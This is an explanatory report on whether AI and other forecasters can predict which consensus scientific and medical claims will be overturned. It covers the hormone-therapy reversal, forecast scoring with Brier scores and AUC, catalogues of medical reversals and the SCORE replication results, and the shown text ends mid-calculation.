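# Can AI forecast which established scientific claims will be overturned?

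## What is being forecast and how a forecast is scored

Later evidence will show that some of the claims scientists and doctors now accept are wrong. Forecasting which claims will be overturned means assigning each one a probability before that evidence arrives. Researchers have tried this with expert panels, prediction markets, statistical models trained on the features of papers and, more recently, large language models. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as the event's probability. This work is part of metascience, the study of how research works. Its practical aim is to direct the limited money and time for re-testing to the claims that most need it.

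A *consensus claim* is a statement that most specialists in a field accept and rely on, usually with more than one study behind it. It counts as *overturned* when a judge finds it wrong under a criterion fixed in advance. A *fragility estimate* is the probability that a given claim will be overturned by a given date.

### Hormones and heart disease

In the 1990s many American doctors believed that hormones taken after menopause protected women's hearts, in addition to their undisputed effect of easing hot flashes. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that grades preventive care, reviewed the evidence in *Postmenopausal Hormone Prophylaxis* (1996). The evidence came from observational studies, which compare people who chose a treatment with people who did not. In overviews of those studies, the risk of coronary heart disease was 37–44% lower among women who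 had ever taken estrogen. The panel knew that these women were also thinner, richer, better educated and more likely to exercise, but thought such differences "unlikely to account for the large and consistent effects". Shortly before 2002, at least 40% of postmenopausal women in the United States were using hormone therapy, according to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Health Outcomes* (2013) by Manson, Chlebowski and colleagues.

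The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a large federally funded research programme, tested the belief by randomly assigning 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to a daily pill of estrogen plus progestin or to a placebo. Its investigators stopped the trial early, after an average of 5.2 years, because breast cancers had crossed a preset limit and the harms overall outweighed the benefits. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Rossouw, Anderson and colleagues, 2002) reported 164 cases of coronary heart disease among the 8,506 women on hormones and 122 among the 8,102 on placebo. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which events occur in two groups, was 1.29, where 1 means no difference. The excess was small in absolute terms, about 7 cases a year for every 10,000 women, but doctors had expected a large reduction.

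*Effect of Hormone Replacement Therapy on Cardiovascular Outcomes*, a pooled analysis of ten randomised trials with 38,908 participants, also found no effect on coronary events. Doctors call an episode like this a *medical reversal*, in which a later, more rigorous trial finds that a practice already in use is no better, or is worse, than the one it replaced or than not using it at all.

### What fell and what did not

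It is easy to say that "hormone therapy was overturned", and the phrase runs together several things that had different fates.

One was a single finding from the Nurses' Health Study, a long-running study of American nurses. Current estrogen users had about 0.56 times the risk of major coronary disease of women who did not take it. That figure may be accurate for those nurses, and other observational studies kept finding something similar. Another was the consensus claim that the hormones *caused* the lower risk. A third was the theory behind that claim, that estrogen protects the arteries, partly by improving cholesterol. In the WHI trial, the hormones did improve cholesterol, lowering "bad" (LDL) cholesterol by 12.7% and raising "good" (HDL) cholesterol by 7.3% relative to placebo, but the women had no fewer heart attacks. The last was the medical practice of prescribing hormones to healthy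 women to prevent disease. The trial discredited that practice, but the same drugs are still used to treat menopausal symptoms. *The Women's Health Initiative Randomized Trials and Clinical Practice* (Manson, Crandall and colleagues, 2024) supports starting them before age 60 when those symptoms are bothersome.

Even what doctors were once advised to do can be hard to establish later. *Tips from Other Journals* (Sadovsky, 2004) said that the American College of Physicians had recommended offering hormones to all postmenopausal women. *Guidelines For Postmenopausal Preventive Hormone Therapy* (Moy and Realini, 1993) reviewed the College's guideline when it was new and found no single recommendation in it, only risk estimates for doctor and patient to discuss. It also pointed out that the estimates came entirely from observational studies and that estrogen users might live more healthily. The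 Task Force in 1996 likewise advised doctors to counsel all women, not to treat all of them. Anyone who collects past reversals therefore needs the wording of the time, because later summaries tend to make the old consensus seem firmer than it was.

A claim can also change without being overturned. It is refined when the direction of the effect holds but the estimated size changes. For example, the Task Force cited an estimate that estrogen cut hip fractures by 25%, and the WHI trial found a 34% reduction. A claim is narrowed when it turns out to hold for fewer people or under fewer conditions. Some researchers now argue that hormones protect the heart only if women start them near menopause. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a recent review, traces this "timing hypothesis" to later subgroup analyses of the WHI data. The support is thin so far. In the 2013 figures from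 Manson and colleagues, the hazard ratio for coronary disease on the combined pill was similar at all ages, and the trend favoring younger women on estrogen alone was not statistically significant. A treatment can also be replaced while the claim about it still stands. If a better drug for bones became available, it would replace estrogen for that use without anyone having shown that estrogen fails to protect bone.

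A forecaster who counts all of these changes as overturnings will get a much higher rate from the same history than one who counts only outright failures, and will think science very fragile.

### Writing a question that can be scored

"Will this be overturned?" has no answer until it specifies the exact claim, a deadline, the evidence that would count, and the person or body that judges. In the hormone case, a different choice for any of these could have changed the result.

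Claims about combined pills and estrogen alone need separate forecasts because the two treatments had different results. With fuller records, Manson and colleagues put the hazard ratio for coronary disease at 1.18 for the combination and 0.94 for estrogen alone. "Does not prevent heart disease" and "causes heart disease" are also different claims. For the combined pills, the 2002 report gave two 95% confidence intervals (ranges of values compatible with the data). The uncorrected interval, 1.02 to 1.63, points to harm. The interval corrected for the investigators' repeated looks at the accumulating results, 0.85 to 1.97, leaves harm unproven. Both exclude a benefit close to 40%.

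**The deadline.** A consensus claim usually stands until somebody tests it properly. Leaving aside claims that fall without a decisive test, the fragility estimate is a product:

P(overturned by the deadline) = P(a decisive test reports by then) × P(the claim fails, given such a test)

If a good trial has a 90% chance of reporting in time and the claim has a 40% chance of failing it, the fragility estimate is 36%. If nobody plans a trial and the chance of one reporting in time drops to 5%, the estimate drops to 2%, though the claim is no sounder. A low estimate can therefore mean that a claim is sound or that it is unlikely to be tested in time.

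In August 1998, four years before the WHI result, *Randomized Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin for Secondary Prevention* (Hulley, Grady and colleagues) reported a trial of the same pill in 2,763 women who already had coronary disease. The pill had no overall effect on heart attacks and coronary deaths, which occurred in 172 women on hormones and 176 on placebo (hazard ratio 0.99, confidence interval 0.80 to 1.22). Most specialists thought the consensus still stood, because the women were already ill and the hazard ratio fell from 1.52 in the first year to 0.67 in the fourth and fifth. *Hormone Replacement* (1998), a commentary published that November, suggested that the late improvement might be real. Without a rule set beforehand for what evidence would count as overturning the consensus, a believer and a sceptic could each have said the trial supported their view.

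After the WHI result, the US Preventive Services Task Force listed coronary disease among the harms of combined therapy and concluded, in *Postmenopausal Hormone Replacement Therapy for the Primary Prevention of Chronic Conditions*, that harms probably exceeded preventive benefits in most women. Regulators have since moved in the other direction. In November 2025, US health officials said that starting early may reduce cardiovascular disease, but according to Manatt's *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy*, none of the studies they cited for removing the warnings was a large, randomised, placebo-controlled trial. In February 2026, the Food and Drug Administration removed heart disease from the most prominent warning on six products (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA approves labeling changes for six menopausal hormone therapy products*). The FDA announcement cited fewer deaths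 and fractures among women who started early, not fewer heart attacks. None of this restores the 1996 claim, but the WHI investigators and the regulator could give different answers to a loosely worded question.

In the autumn of 1998, then, a careful question might have read like this:

> Will a randomised, placebo-controlled trial of daily estrogen plus progestin show by 31 December 2008 that the treatment does not reduce coronary heart disease (heart attack or coronary death) by 20% or more? The trial must include at least 10,000 postmenopausal women, at least 80% of them without known heart disease. The answer is yes if the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio in the first full report is entirely above 0.80, using the interval corrected for repeated analyses if the report gives one. If no such report appears by then, the answer is no. Two cardiologists and a statistician, named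 today and unconnected with the trial, decide the answer by majority vote.

The deadline comes from the Task Force, which in 1996 expected WHI results in 8 to 12 years. The 20% threshold is about half the benefit the Task Force had reported. The WHI trial resolves the question as yes because its corrected interval began at 0.85, above the 0.80 that marks a 20% reduction. The 2013 figures for estrogen alone would narrowly resolve it as no, because that interval began at 0.78. Any threshold will produce close cases, and the remedy is to publish the rule early and keep to it.

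A forecaster answering in 1998 would have had evidence on both sides. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a pooled analysis of observational studies, published that year, that put the relative risk on combined therapy at 0.66. The new null trial and a well-known source of bias counted against that result. A probability somewhere in the middle would have been defensible, and useful to a doctor who had been treating the matter as settled.

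### Replication, reproduction and robustness

Most forecasting research has used a simpler question, whether a published result would hold up if repeated. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) distinguishes three checks. A *replication* tests an earlier claim with new or independent data. A *reproduction* repeats the original analysis on the original data. A *robustness* check tests how far other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar result.

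A finding can pass one check and fail another. A coding error may make a reproduction fail even though the effect is real, and a result that arose by chance can still be reproduced perfectly. Passing any one of the three checks does not show that a causal interpretation is right.

### The Brier score, calibration and AUC

Once questions have answers, the forecasts need marks. The usual one is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the claim fell and 0 if it stood:

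Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes a claim has probability *p* of being overturned but reports *f*, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f = p.

Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts. Put together all the claims that received the same probability. For each group *k*, let nₖ be the number of claims, fₖ the stated probability and ōₖ the share that actually fell, and let ō be the share that fell overall. Then:

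Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term, *calibration*, measures how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and zero is a perfect score. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the claims given a 20% chance of being overturned will be. The middle term, *resolution*, is subtracted, so a larger value is better. It is large when the groups of claims given the same probability have very different failure rates from one another. The last term, *uncertainty*, depends only on the set of claims and is the same for every forecaster.

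*Discrimination* is the ability to separate claims that fail from claims that hold. Resolution is one measure of it, but *AUC* (area under the curve) is more common. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen claim that failed was given a higher probability of failing than a randomly chosen claim that held, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

Two imaginary forecasters make the differences visible. Both assess the same five claims, of which A and B later fall.

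| | Outcome | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | overturned | 50% | 90% |
| Claim B | overturned | 50% | 90% |
| Claim C | stands | 40% | 90% |
| Claim D | stands | 40% | 10% |
| Claim E | stands | 40% | 10% |
| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.196 | 0.170 |
| Calibration term (lower is better) | | 0.196 | 0.037 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Uncertainty | | 0.240 | 0.240 |
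| **AUC** (higher is better) | | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The cautious forecaster gave both overturned claims higher probabilities than all the sound ones, so its AUC is perfect. But its probabilities barely differ, and the small penalties add up. The bold forecaster made one bad mistake, on claim C, which accounts for 0.81 of its total penalty of 0.85 before averaging. Its other four forecasts were so nearly right that it still has the better Brier score. The cautious forecaster's ranking is better for deciding which two claims to re-test first, but the bold forecaster's probabilities are closer to the outcomes overall.

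If the bold forecaster had given 100% and 0% instead of 90% and 10%, its Brier score would have worsened to 0.200, behind the cautious forecaster's, but its AUC would not have changed, because AUC depends only on how the forecasts rank the claims. Five claims are also far too few to establish which forecaster is better. If claim C had been overturned as well, the Brier scores would have been 0.010 for the bold forecaster and 0.236 for the cautious one, and their ranking on AUC would have reversed.

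Brier scores can also mislead when few claims are overturned. Suppose that 5 of every 100 consensus claims are overturned within the forecast period. Someone who knows this rate and forecasts 5% for every claim gets a Brier score of 0.0475, much better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Yet these forecasts don't distinguish the five claims from the rest, so their AUC is 0.5. A Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from always forecasting the *base rate*, the share of comparable claims that were overturned.

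### Single findings are not consensus claims

The largest test of such forecasts so far is SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that ran from 2019 to 2026. Its teams drew claims from 3,900 social-science papers and asked people and machines to predict which would replicate. Researchers then tried to replicate claims from 164 of the papers, and about half replicated, according to the Center for Open Science. Each forecast was about a claim from a single paper, whereas this report is about claims that many studies support. There are good reasons to doubt that skill at forecasting the first kind carries over to the second.

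A single finding often fails because of chance, through a small sample, a lucky result, or an analysis chosen after seeing the data. Many independent studies tend to average out such accidents, but they can't average out a flaw they share. The many studies of hormones and the heart, some of them very large, had similar results, very likely in part because the women who chose hormones in each study were healthy and well-off. A forecaster asked in 1996 whether another observational study would find lower risk among estrogen users should have said yes, and would have scored well even if they were entirely wrong about whether estrogen prevents heart attacks.

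Some of the skill may still transfer. Moy and Realini saw the weakness in 1993 by asking who chooses to take hormones, and a good judge of single papers asks similar questions. Measuring how much transfers is hard because the outcomes are few and take years to arrive. Organisers can arrange hundreds of replications of single findings within a few years and pick the papers at random. The WHI trial took a decade from its design to its first main result, and the consensus claims chosen for trials of that size are ones that matter and that someone already doubts. The claims with known outcomes are therefore an unrepresentative sample of those that doctors and scientists rely on.

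## Medical reversals as test cases

Testing a forecaster requires past cases with known outcomes, and researchers have already collected several hundred in medicine. Many come from the oncologist Vinay Prasad and various co-authors, who read through leading journals looking for medical reversals. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) found 146 in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 more in the same journal from 2011 to 2017 and in *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) found 64 in three cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

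### How a catalogue is made

One case that illustrates the 2019 procedure is the thigh-length compression stockings that hospitals gave stroke patients to prevent blood clots in the legs.

Two reviewers independently examined each original article and kept the randomised trials that tested a medical practice, which could be a drug, an operation, a device, a screening test or a way of organising care. They excluded trials of purely biological questions, such as what testosterone does to muscle mass. This left 3,017 of the 7,036 articles.

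The reviewers then sorted the practices into new and established. A practice was new if doctors used it only in clinical trials. It was established if a guideline supported it or there was other proof of its use outside research, even if that use was not widespread. The stockings counted as established because national stroke guidelines recommended them. Removing 1,373 trials of new practices left 1,644 trials.

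The reviewers then coded each trial's result. A trial was positive if it met its primary endpoint, the main outcome it was designed to measure. It was negative if it missed that endpoint, or if it measured something like death or quality of life and failed to show that the practice beat an older or lesser treatment. In trials designed to show that one treatment is no worse than another, staying within the preset margin counted as positive. When a trial compared two established treatments, the more expensive one had to do better for the result to count as positive. The reviewers set a trial aside as inconclusive if its results were mixed or if the trial stopped early for reasons other than futility or harm. In the stockings trial, clots formed in 10% of the 1,265 patients who wore stockings and 10.5% of the 1,262 who did not, so the result was clearly negative and the trial became one of 415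 tentative reversals.

Finally, the team checked the cases against systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question under fixed rules. They looked first for a review from Cochrane, a network known for careful work, and then for one in another good journal. They removed 19 cases in which a review contradicted the trial. Of the remaining 396, reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive on 109, and the team found no review for the other 78. A review could confirm a reversal only if it included the trial in question and drew its conclusions from randomised trials alone. A 2010 Cochrane review advised against routine use of the stockings, but it didn't count as confirmation because it had not included the trial.

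Four physicians reviewed the final list. Herrera-Perez and colleagues told their peer reviewers that the whole project took 7,000 person-hours and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The check against reviews is weaker than it sounds, because a review that includes the trial partly repeats the trial's data, and the team did not assess the quality of the reviews. The team also did not look for practices that a trial upheld but later reviews contradicted, so none were added to the list.

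### What the entries contain

A trial that fails to show a benefit does not always rule one out. The 2019 catalogue includes a British trial of yearly mammograms from about age 40, with 160,921 women. The relative risk of dying from breast cancer was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.04, so the data were compatible with anything from a one-third cut in breast cancer deaths to a slight increase. Under the rule in the hormone question above, which required the whole interval to lie above 0.80, this trial would not have overturned the claim. Another entry, on the sleeping pill zopiclone, comes from a trial in which 16 people took the drug, 12 took a placebo and 18 had talking therapy.

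The practices on the list are all medical reversals, but only some of them are overturned consensus claims. The list includes vitamin A for newborns, which one expert group supported even though the World Health Organization had said that the evidence was too thin for a recommendation. It also includes wearable activity trackers for weight loss. When a peer reviewer asked whether the definition of "established" was too permissive, the team conceded that the practices ranged "from some use to near total use".

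The entries are also individual trials, so the same practice can appear more than once. Two of the 20 cases that the team summarised in the article are about coronary bypass surgery on a beating heart. An entry's date can also be later than the reversal. Hormone therapy appears under a follow-up paper from 2013 because the search began the year after the WHI's first report. A forecaster asked to predict that reversal from the evidence of 2012 would already have the first report, published ten years earlier.

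Some cases are better described as a narrowing of the original claim than as a reversal. Haslam and colleagues give the example of erlotinib and gefitinib, two lung cancer drugs that came into use after a trial showed a small gain in survival. Later trials showed no gain, and researchers then found that the drugs help patients whose tumours carry particular mutations.

### Working through the denominators

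How common reversal looks depends on what one divides by.

| | Prasad and colleagues | Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Haslam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 2,044 | 7,036 | 5,592 |
| Studies of a medical practice | 1,344 (all designs) | 3,017 (randomised trials) | 1,542 (randomised trials) |
| Of these, tests of an established practice | 363 (27%) | 1,644 (54%) | 495 (32%) |
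| Reversals | 146 | 396 | 64 |
| Reversals as a share of all articles | 7% | 6% | 1% |
| As a share of studies of a practice | 11% | 13% | 4% |
| **As a share of tests of an established practice** | **40%** | **24%** | **13%** |

The bottom row is the most useful to a forecaster, because a trial of a new drug cannot overturn a practice already in use. The other two shares fall whenever a journal publishes more studies of new treatments, even if established practices are no sounder.

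An earlier survey by Prasad's group covered one year of the *New England Journal* and found 16 reversals among 124 articles on medical practice, or 13%. Retraction Watch's *So how often does medical consensus turn out to be wrong?* (2011) mistakenly multiplied that 13% by the four years of medical school to get 52%, and suggested that the old saying that half of what students learn will prove wrong or out of date might be close to the truth. The site corrected the post that night, after a reader pointed out that four years of reversals also come from four years of articles, so the share stays at 13%.

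Differences in study design probably explain little of the fall from 40% in the 2013 catalogue to 24% in the 2019 one. The 2013 catalogue included observational studies and the 2019 one did not, but 76% of the 2013 reversals came from randomised trials, compared with 68% of all the studies of a practice, according to the medical blog Science-Based Medicine. The removal of doubtful cases also explains little, because restoring the 19 removed cases would raise the 2019 figure only from 24% to 25%.

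Most of the difference comes from the share of trials that each team counted as tests of an established practice. Reversals made up a similar share of all studies of a practice in both catalogues, 11% and 13%. But the 2019 team classed 54% of its trials as tests of an established practice, twice the 27% in the earlier work, and dividing by twice as many trials cuts the percentage by nearly half. The later team's broad definition of "established" may have brought in many trials that the earlier team would have called new. The choice of journals probably matters too. In the 2019 data, there were 129 reversals in 1,501 articles (9%) in the *New England Journal*, 154 in 2,911 (5%) in *JAMA* and 113 in 2,624 (4%) in the *Lancet*. Separating the two explanations would require the number of established practices tested in each journal, which the published counts do not include.

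The reversal rate also depends on whether inconclusive results are counted. In the 2013 catalogue, 138 of the 363 tests reaffirmed the practice and 79 were inconclusive. Excluding the inconclusive tests raises the reversal rate from 40% to 51%.

Established practices failed less often in the cancer journals than in the *New England Journal*. In the cancer journals, 68 of the 495 trials of established practices were negative (14%), as were 480 of the 1,047 trials of new ones (46%), a figure inferred from the team's counts. In the *New England Journal* from 2001 to 2010, established practices failed more often than new ones (40% versus 17%). One possible reason is that a leading general journal publishes trials of new cancer drugs mainly when the drugs work, while specialist journals also publish the failures. Haslam and colleagues add that people without medical degrees in oncology did the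 first screening and may have missed some reversals.

### Why none of these figures is the chance that a practice will fall

Researchers tend to test practices they already have some doubt about, because a large trial is expensive and few people would pay for one, or let patients be assigned to treatments at random, if they were sure of the answer. The claims doctors are most sure of are therefore rarely counted in the denominator of a reversal rate. As an extreme example, a reader of the Retraction Watch post said the *New England Journal* is unlikely to publish a debate on whether the heart helps circulate the blood.

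Editors' choices are a second source of selection. Prasad told Retraction Watch that the *New England Journal* probably publishes more reversals than other journals because good ones are large randomised trials, which editors of leading journals want. Science-Based Medicine suspected that authors select too, since they may think a trial worth sending to such a journal when it shows that a common treatment fails.

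A hypothetical example shows how much selective testing and publication can raise the reversal rate. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 100 do not work. Researchers test 160, partly because they doubted them, and 40 fail. Leading journals publish all 40 failures but only 60 of the 120 trials that upheld a practice. The reversal rate is then 40% in those journals, 25% among tested practices and 10% among all practices. Among the 840 untested practices, 60 do not work, or about 7%.

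The bias could also go in the opposite direction. Prasad noted that trials cover only a fraction of the practices that could be tested, and expected that more reversals would be found. Funding also affects which reversals are found. Companies helped to fund 41% of the oncology reversals but, over a similar period, 78% of all randomised oncology trials. If companies seldom pay to re-test treatments they already sell, some weak practices may go untested for decades. So the catalogues certainly understate the number of unsound practices, even though they probably overstate the share of practices that are unsound.

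The bottom row of the table is a rough estimate of the second factor in the previous section's product, the chance that a claim fails given a decisive test. It applies to practices likely to attract a trial whose results reach a leading journal. The catalogues give little evidence about the first factor, the chance that a test reports in time. The oncology practices had been in use for a median of at least nine years (range 1 to 50) before the trials that reversed them, but that figure excludes practices that have not yet had a trial.

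Doubts about individual cases add to the uncertainty. If we count only the reversals that a systematic review confirmed, the rate falls from 24% to 13% in the general journals (209 of 1,644) and from 13% to 4% in oncology (20 of 495). In oncology, 41 of the 64 reversals had no review. These lower figures are too strict as estimates, because the lack of a review is not evidence that a practice works. Someone evidently from the study's team replied to a sceptic under the Retraction Watch post that the reversing trials were typically larger or better controlled than the work they contradicted, and often larger than all of it combined.

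### Starting from the claims

The catalogues start from the trials that overturned earlier claims. Researchers can also start from the original claims and track what happened to them, so that they also count the claims that held up.

In *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2005) examined 49 clinical studies published between 1990 and 2003 that had each been cited more than 1,000 times. In 45 of them, the researchers claimed that a treatment or preventive measure worked. Ioannidis compared each of these 45 with later research that was of similar size or larger, or better controlled. Later studies contradicted 7 (16%), found much weaker or more limited effects for another 7 (16%), and replicated 20 (44%). No later study had seriously tested the remaining 11 (24%). Of the 34 claims that were tested, 21% were contradicted.

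His categories roughly match the distinction between overturning a claim and refining or narrowing it. For example, two early trials found that stents, small tubes that hold an artery open, reduced the need for repeat procedures by 31% and 42% compared with balloon treatment alone. A pooled analysis of almost 10,000 patients found a reduction of about 10%. The claim that stents help held up, but the benefit was much smaller than the early trials had suggested.

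Later work contradicted or weakened 5 of the 6 non-randomised studies in this sample but only 9 of the 39 randomised trials. Those 9 trials were also smaller, with a median of 624 participants, compared with 2,165 for the 30 that were replicated or unchallenged. A forecaster could use both study design and size, but the evidence comes from very few cases, and some of them overlap. Of the 7 contradicted studies, 2 concerned hormones and the heart and 3 concerned vitamin E and the heart, so the 7 represent about four separate claims. Agreement among studies was a poor guide for vitamin E, as it was for hormones. Two large observational studies and a randomised trial of 2,002 patients all pointed to a benefit from vitamin E, but a larger trial found none.

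Heavy citation also reintroduces a selection effect. Ioannidis noted that a much-cited claim attracts interest, which makes a large follow-up trial more likely. For comparison, he matched each study with a less-cited one from the same journal and year. Later research contradicted 2 of the 49 less-cited studies and weakened the claims of 8. The sample was too small to show whether much-cited claims fail more often.

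A broader sample gives a lower rate. In *Evidence reversals in primary care research*, Ruchon, Grad and colleagues compared the conclusions of 408 randomised trials, mostly from 2002 to 2005, with the entries in a clinical reference work as of 2019. An alerting service had summarised the trials for family doctors after screening them for validity and relevance. The evidence had reversed for 35 trials (9%). In 18 of them, a treatment that had seemed to work no longer did, and in the other 17, a treatment that had seemed useless turned out to help. The 9% is not the share of retested findings that were overturned, because the 359 trials classed as "not reversed" include findings that nobody had tested again as well as findings that later research confirmed.

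This team also looked for trial features that could predict reversal. In *Medical reversals in primary health care*, an earlier version of the analysis, Ruchon (2019) identified the year, the level of evidence and a measure of group size as the most promising predictors, but cautioned that 34 reversals were too few to be conclusive. The published paper found no statistically significant association between any feature of a trial and its later reversal. Screening had already removed the weakest trials, which may explain this result.

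Both projects tracked individual published findings. Some supported a consensus and others were new claims that few doctors had yet acted on, so neither project measures how often consensus claims are overturned.

### What a forecaster's test set needs

A list of only reversals cannot test a forecaster. Someone who gives every claim a 100% chance of being overturned gets a perfect Brier score of 0, and AUC cannot be calculated because there are no surviving claims to rank against the failures. The list also needs practices that held up under equally serious testing. Without them, a program can learn to recognise claims from the list by features such as their length. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) tested language models on 395 of the 2019 reversals, which were all labelled "false" and were the longest claims in the collection.

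A fairer set could be built from existing data. The 2013 survey found 146 reversals and 138 reaffirmed practices. In the 2019 work, the upheld practices are among 1,229 trials coded as positive or inconclusive. Using them would require separating the positive trials from the inconclusive ones and checking the practices against systematic reviews, as was done for the reversals.

Each reversal then needs a matching upheld practice, with the same specialty, type of treatment, year and journal, and both claims should be written in the same style and at similar length. The matching should not include the quality of the earlier evidence. If it did, a forecaster would get no credit for knowing that practices based on observational studies are more likely to be overturned.

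The evidence as it stood before the trial is also missing. The catalogue summaries were written afterwards and include the result. Even their background sentences come from people who knew the result and may have chosen details with it in mind. A fair question would supply the guidelines, studies and reviews available on a fixed date before the trial reported, using the same search method for reversals and upheld practices. For the stockings, that means the stroke guidelines and any trials from before 2009. Old documents are enough for a person who doesn't know the case, but a language model's training data may include the result.

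Related entries should also all go in either the training set or the test set. If trials of beating-heart surgery appear in both, a model can score well by memorizing the operation.

A matched set also changes the meaning of the probabilities. Half its claims are reversals because its makers arranged it that way, and a forecaster who is well calibrated on it will give figures that are too high for ordinary practices. The correction uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

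corrected odds = stated odds × (odds of reversal among ordinary practices ÷ odds of reversal in the test set)

Suppose a forecaster gives a practice an 80% chance of reversal, or odds of 4 to 1, in a set where half the practices were reversed. If only 10% of comparable practices are reversed when tested, the corrected odds are 4 × (1/9 ÷ 1), or about 0.44, a probability of 31%. This assumes that the reversed and upheld practices in the set resemble those outside it.

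## Replication results as test cases

Replication projects produce known outcomes much faster than trials of medical practices do, and most tests of forecasters take their outcomes from such projects.

### From papers to labels

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of replications, from SCORE, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. The organisers started with a random sample of 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields from economics to education. They made 1,500 of these eligible for replication.

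The sample stopped being random at the next step, because each paper needed a team willing and able to repeat it. Teams began work on 198 papers and finished 164. Psychology made up 24% of the original sample but 35% of the finished papers, while the shares of education and political science shrank. Much of this selection depended on cost and time, and nobody knows whether expensive studies replicate better or worse than cheap ones.

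For most of the 1,500 papers, the organisers chose a single claim to test, so a paper's label can depend on one claim among many. For 200 papers, they chose several. Every claim had to be a positive result backed by a statistical test, which excluded findings of "no effect" and all qualitative research.

The team then wrote a protocol, and an independent editor sent it to reviewers, including an author of the original study if one agreed. The reviewers asked whether the plan was a "good faith" test of the claim, which does not always mean an exact copy. If a 2009 study of American political behaviour used President Obama as its example, a team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about. In a real case that Tyner and colleagues describe in the contributors' notes,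 the original study linked violence by partners to poor mental health among women in Paraguay, and the replicators tested the link with similar data from Nicaragua. They found an association of similar size. If they had not, either a problem with the claim or the change of country could have explained the result.

After approval, teams preregistered their plans, filing them before doing the research. They collected new data for 98 papers, and for the other 66 they used existing data that the original authors had not analysed.

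### What SCORE found

A claim passed the main test if its replication gave a statistically significant result (one that would be unusual if there were no effect) with the same pattern as the original. Of 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) passed. Some papers contributed many claims, so Tyner and colleagues also weighted the results to make each paper count once. A paper with three tested claims, two of which replicated, counts as two-thirds of a success. By that measure, 80.8 of the 164 papers (49.3%) replicated, with a 95% confidence interval from 43.8% to 54.7%.

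Rates by field ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but education had only 13 papers, and the differences between fields could be due to chance.

The effects were also smaller in the replications. Where possible, the team converted results to a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Part of this drop was inevitable because the organisers chose only positive results, and a study that overestimates an effect is more likely to be positive than one that underestimates it.

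A smaller effect is also harder to detect. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one. If the true effect were half that size, the chance would fall to about 64%. Some replications therefore probably failed even though the effect was real, because the original study had exaggerated its size. In the terms used for hormone therapy, those claims need refining but have not been overturned.

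In 16 papers (9.7%), the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction. If there were no real effect behind any of the failed claims, chance would produce about two such papers. Differences in population, setting or method probably account for many of these results.

### Thirteen definitions of success

Researchers have traditionally judged replications by statistical significance. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard et al., 2025) cites an earlier survey in which 44 of 50 published psychology replications were judged by whether the original study and the replication reached the same conclusion on significance. Statisticians have proposed many alternatives. When Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria to a single set of replication results, the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the criterion.

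| Criterion | The replication succeeds if | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | the two results pooled together are significant in the original direction | 75% |
| Small telescopes | its effect is not significantly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | 69% |
| Bayesian meta-analysis | the pooled results give at least moderate evidence of an effect | 59% |
| Prediction interval | its effect is within the range expected from the uncertainty in both studies | 51% |
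| Subjective interpretation | the replicators or coordinators think it succeeded | 51% |
| Replication Bayes factor | the new data favour an effect like the original over no effect | 50% |
| **Statistical significance** | it is significant by itself, with the original pattern | 49% |
| Sceptical p-value | it would persuade someone sceptical enough to doubt the original | 49% |
| Correspondence test | the two effects are equivalent or differ trivially | 45% |
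| Sum of p-values | the p-values of the two studies add up to less than 0.07 | 42% |
| Original's interval | its effect is inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 39% |
| Bayes factor | the new data favour an effect over none by more than 10 to 1 | 35% |
| Replication's interval | the original effect is inside its own 95% confidence interval | 29% |

Only the significance criterion applied to all 164 papers. The other criteria each applied to between 108 and 157, so a small part of the variation comes from differences in which papers were included.

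An invented example shows how the criteria can disagree. A study of 200 people finds a correlation of 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.38. A replication with 550 people finds 0.10, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.18. The correlations and sample sizes are close to the SCORE medians.

By statistical significance, the replication succeeds, since its interval excludes zero (p = 0.02). By the replication's interval, it fails, because the original 0.25 is well above 0.18. For the meta-analysis, each correlation is first put on a scale suited to averaging (0.255 and 0.100) and then weighted by its sample size minus 3:

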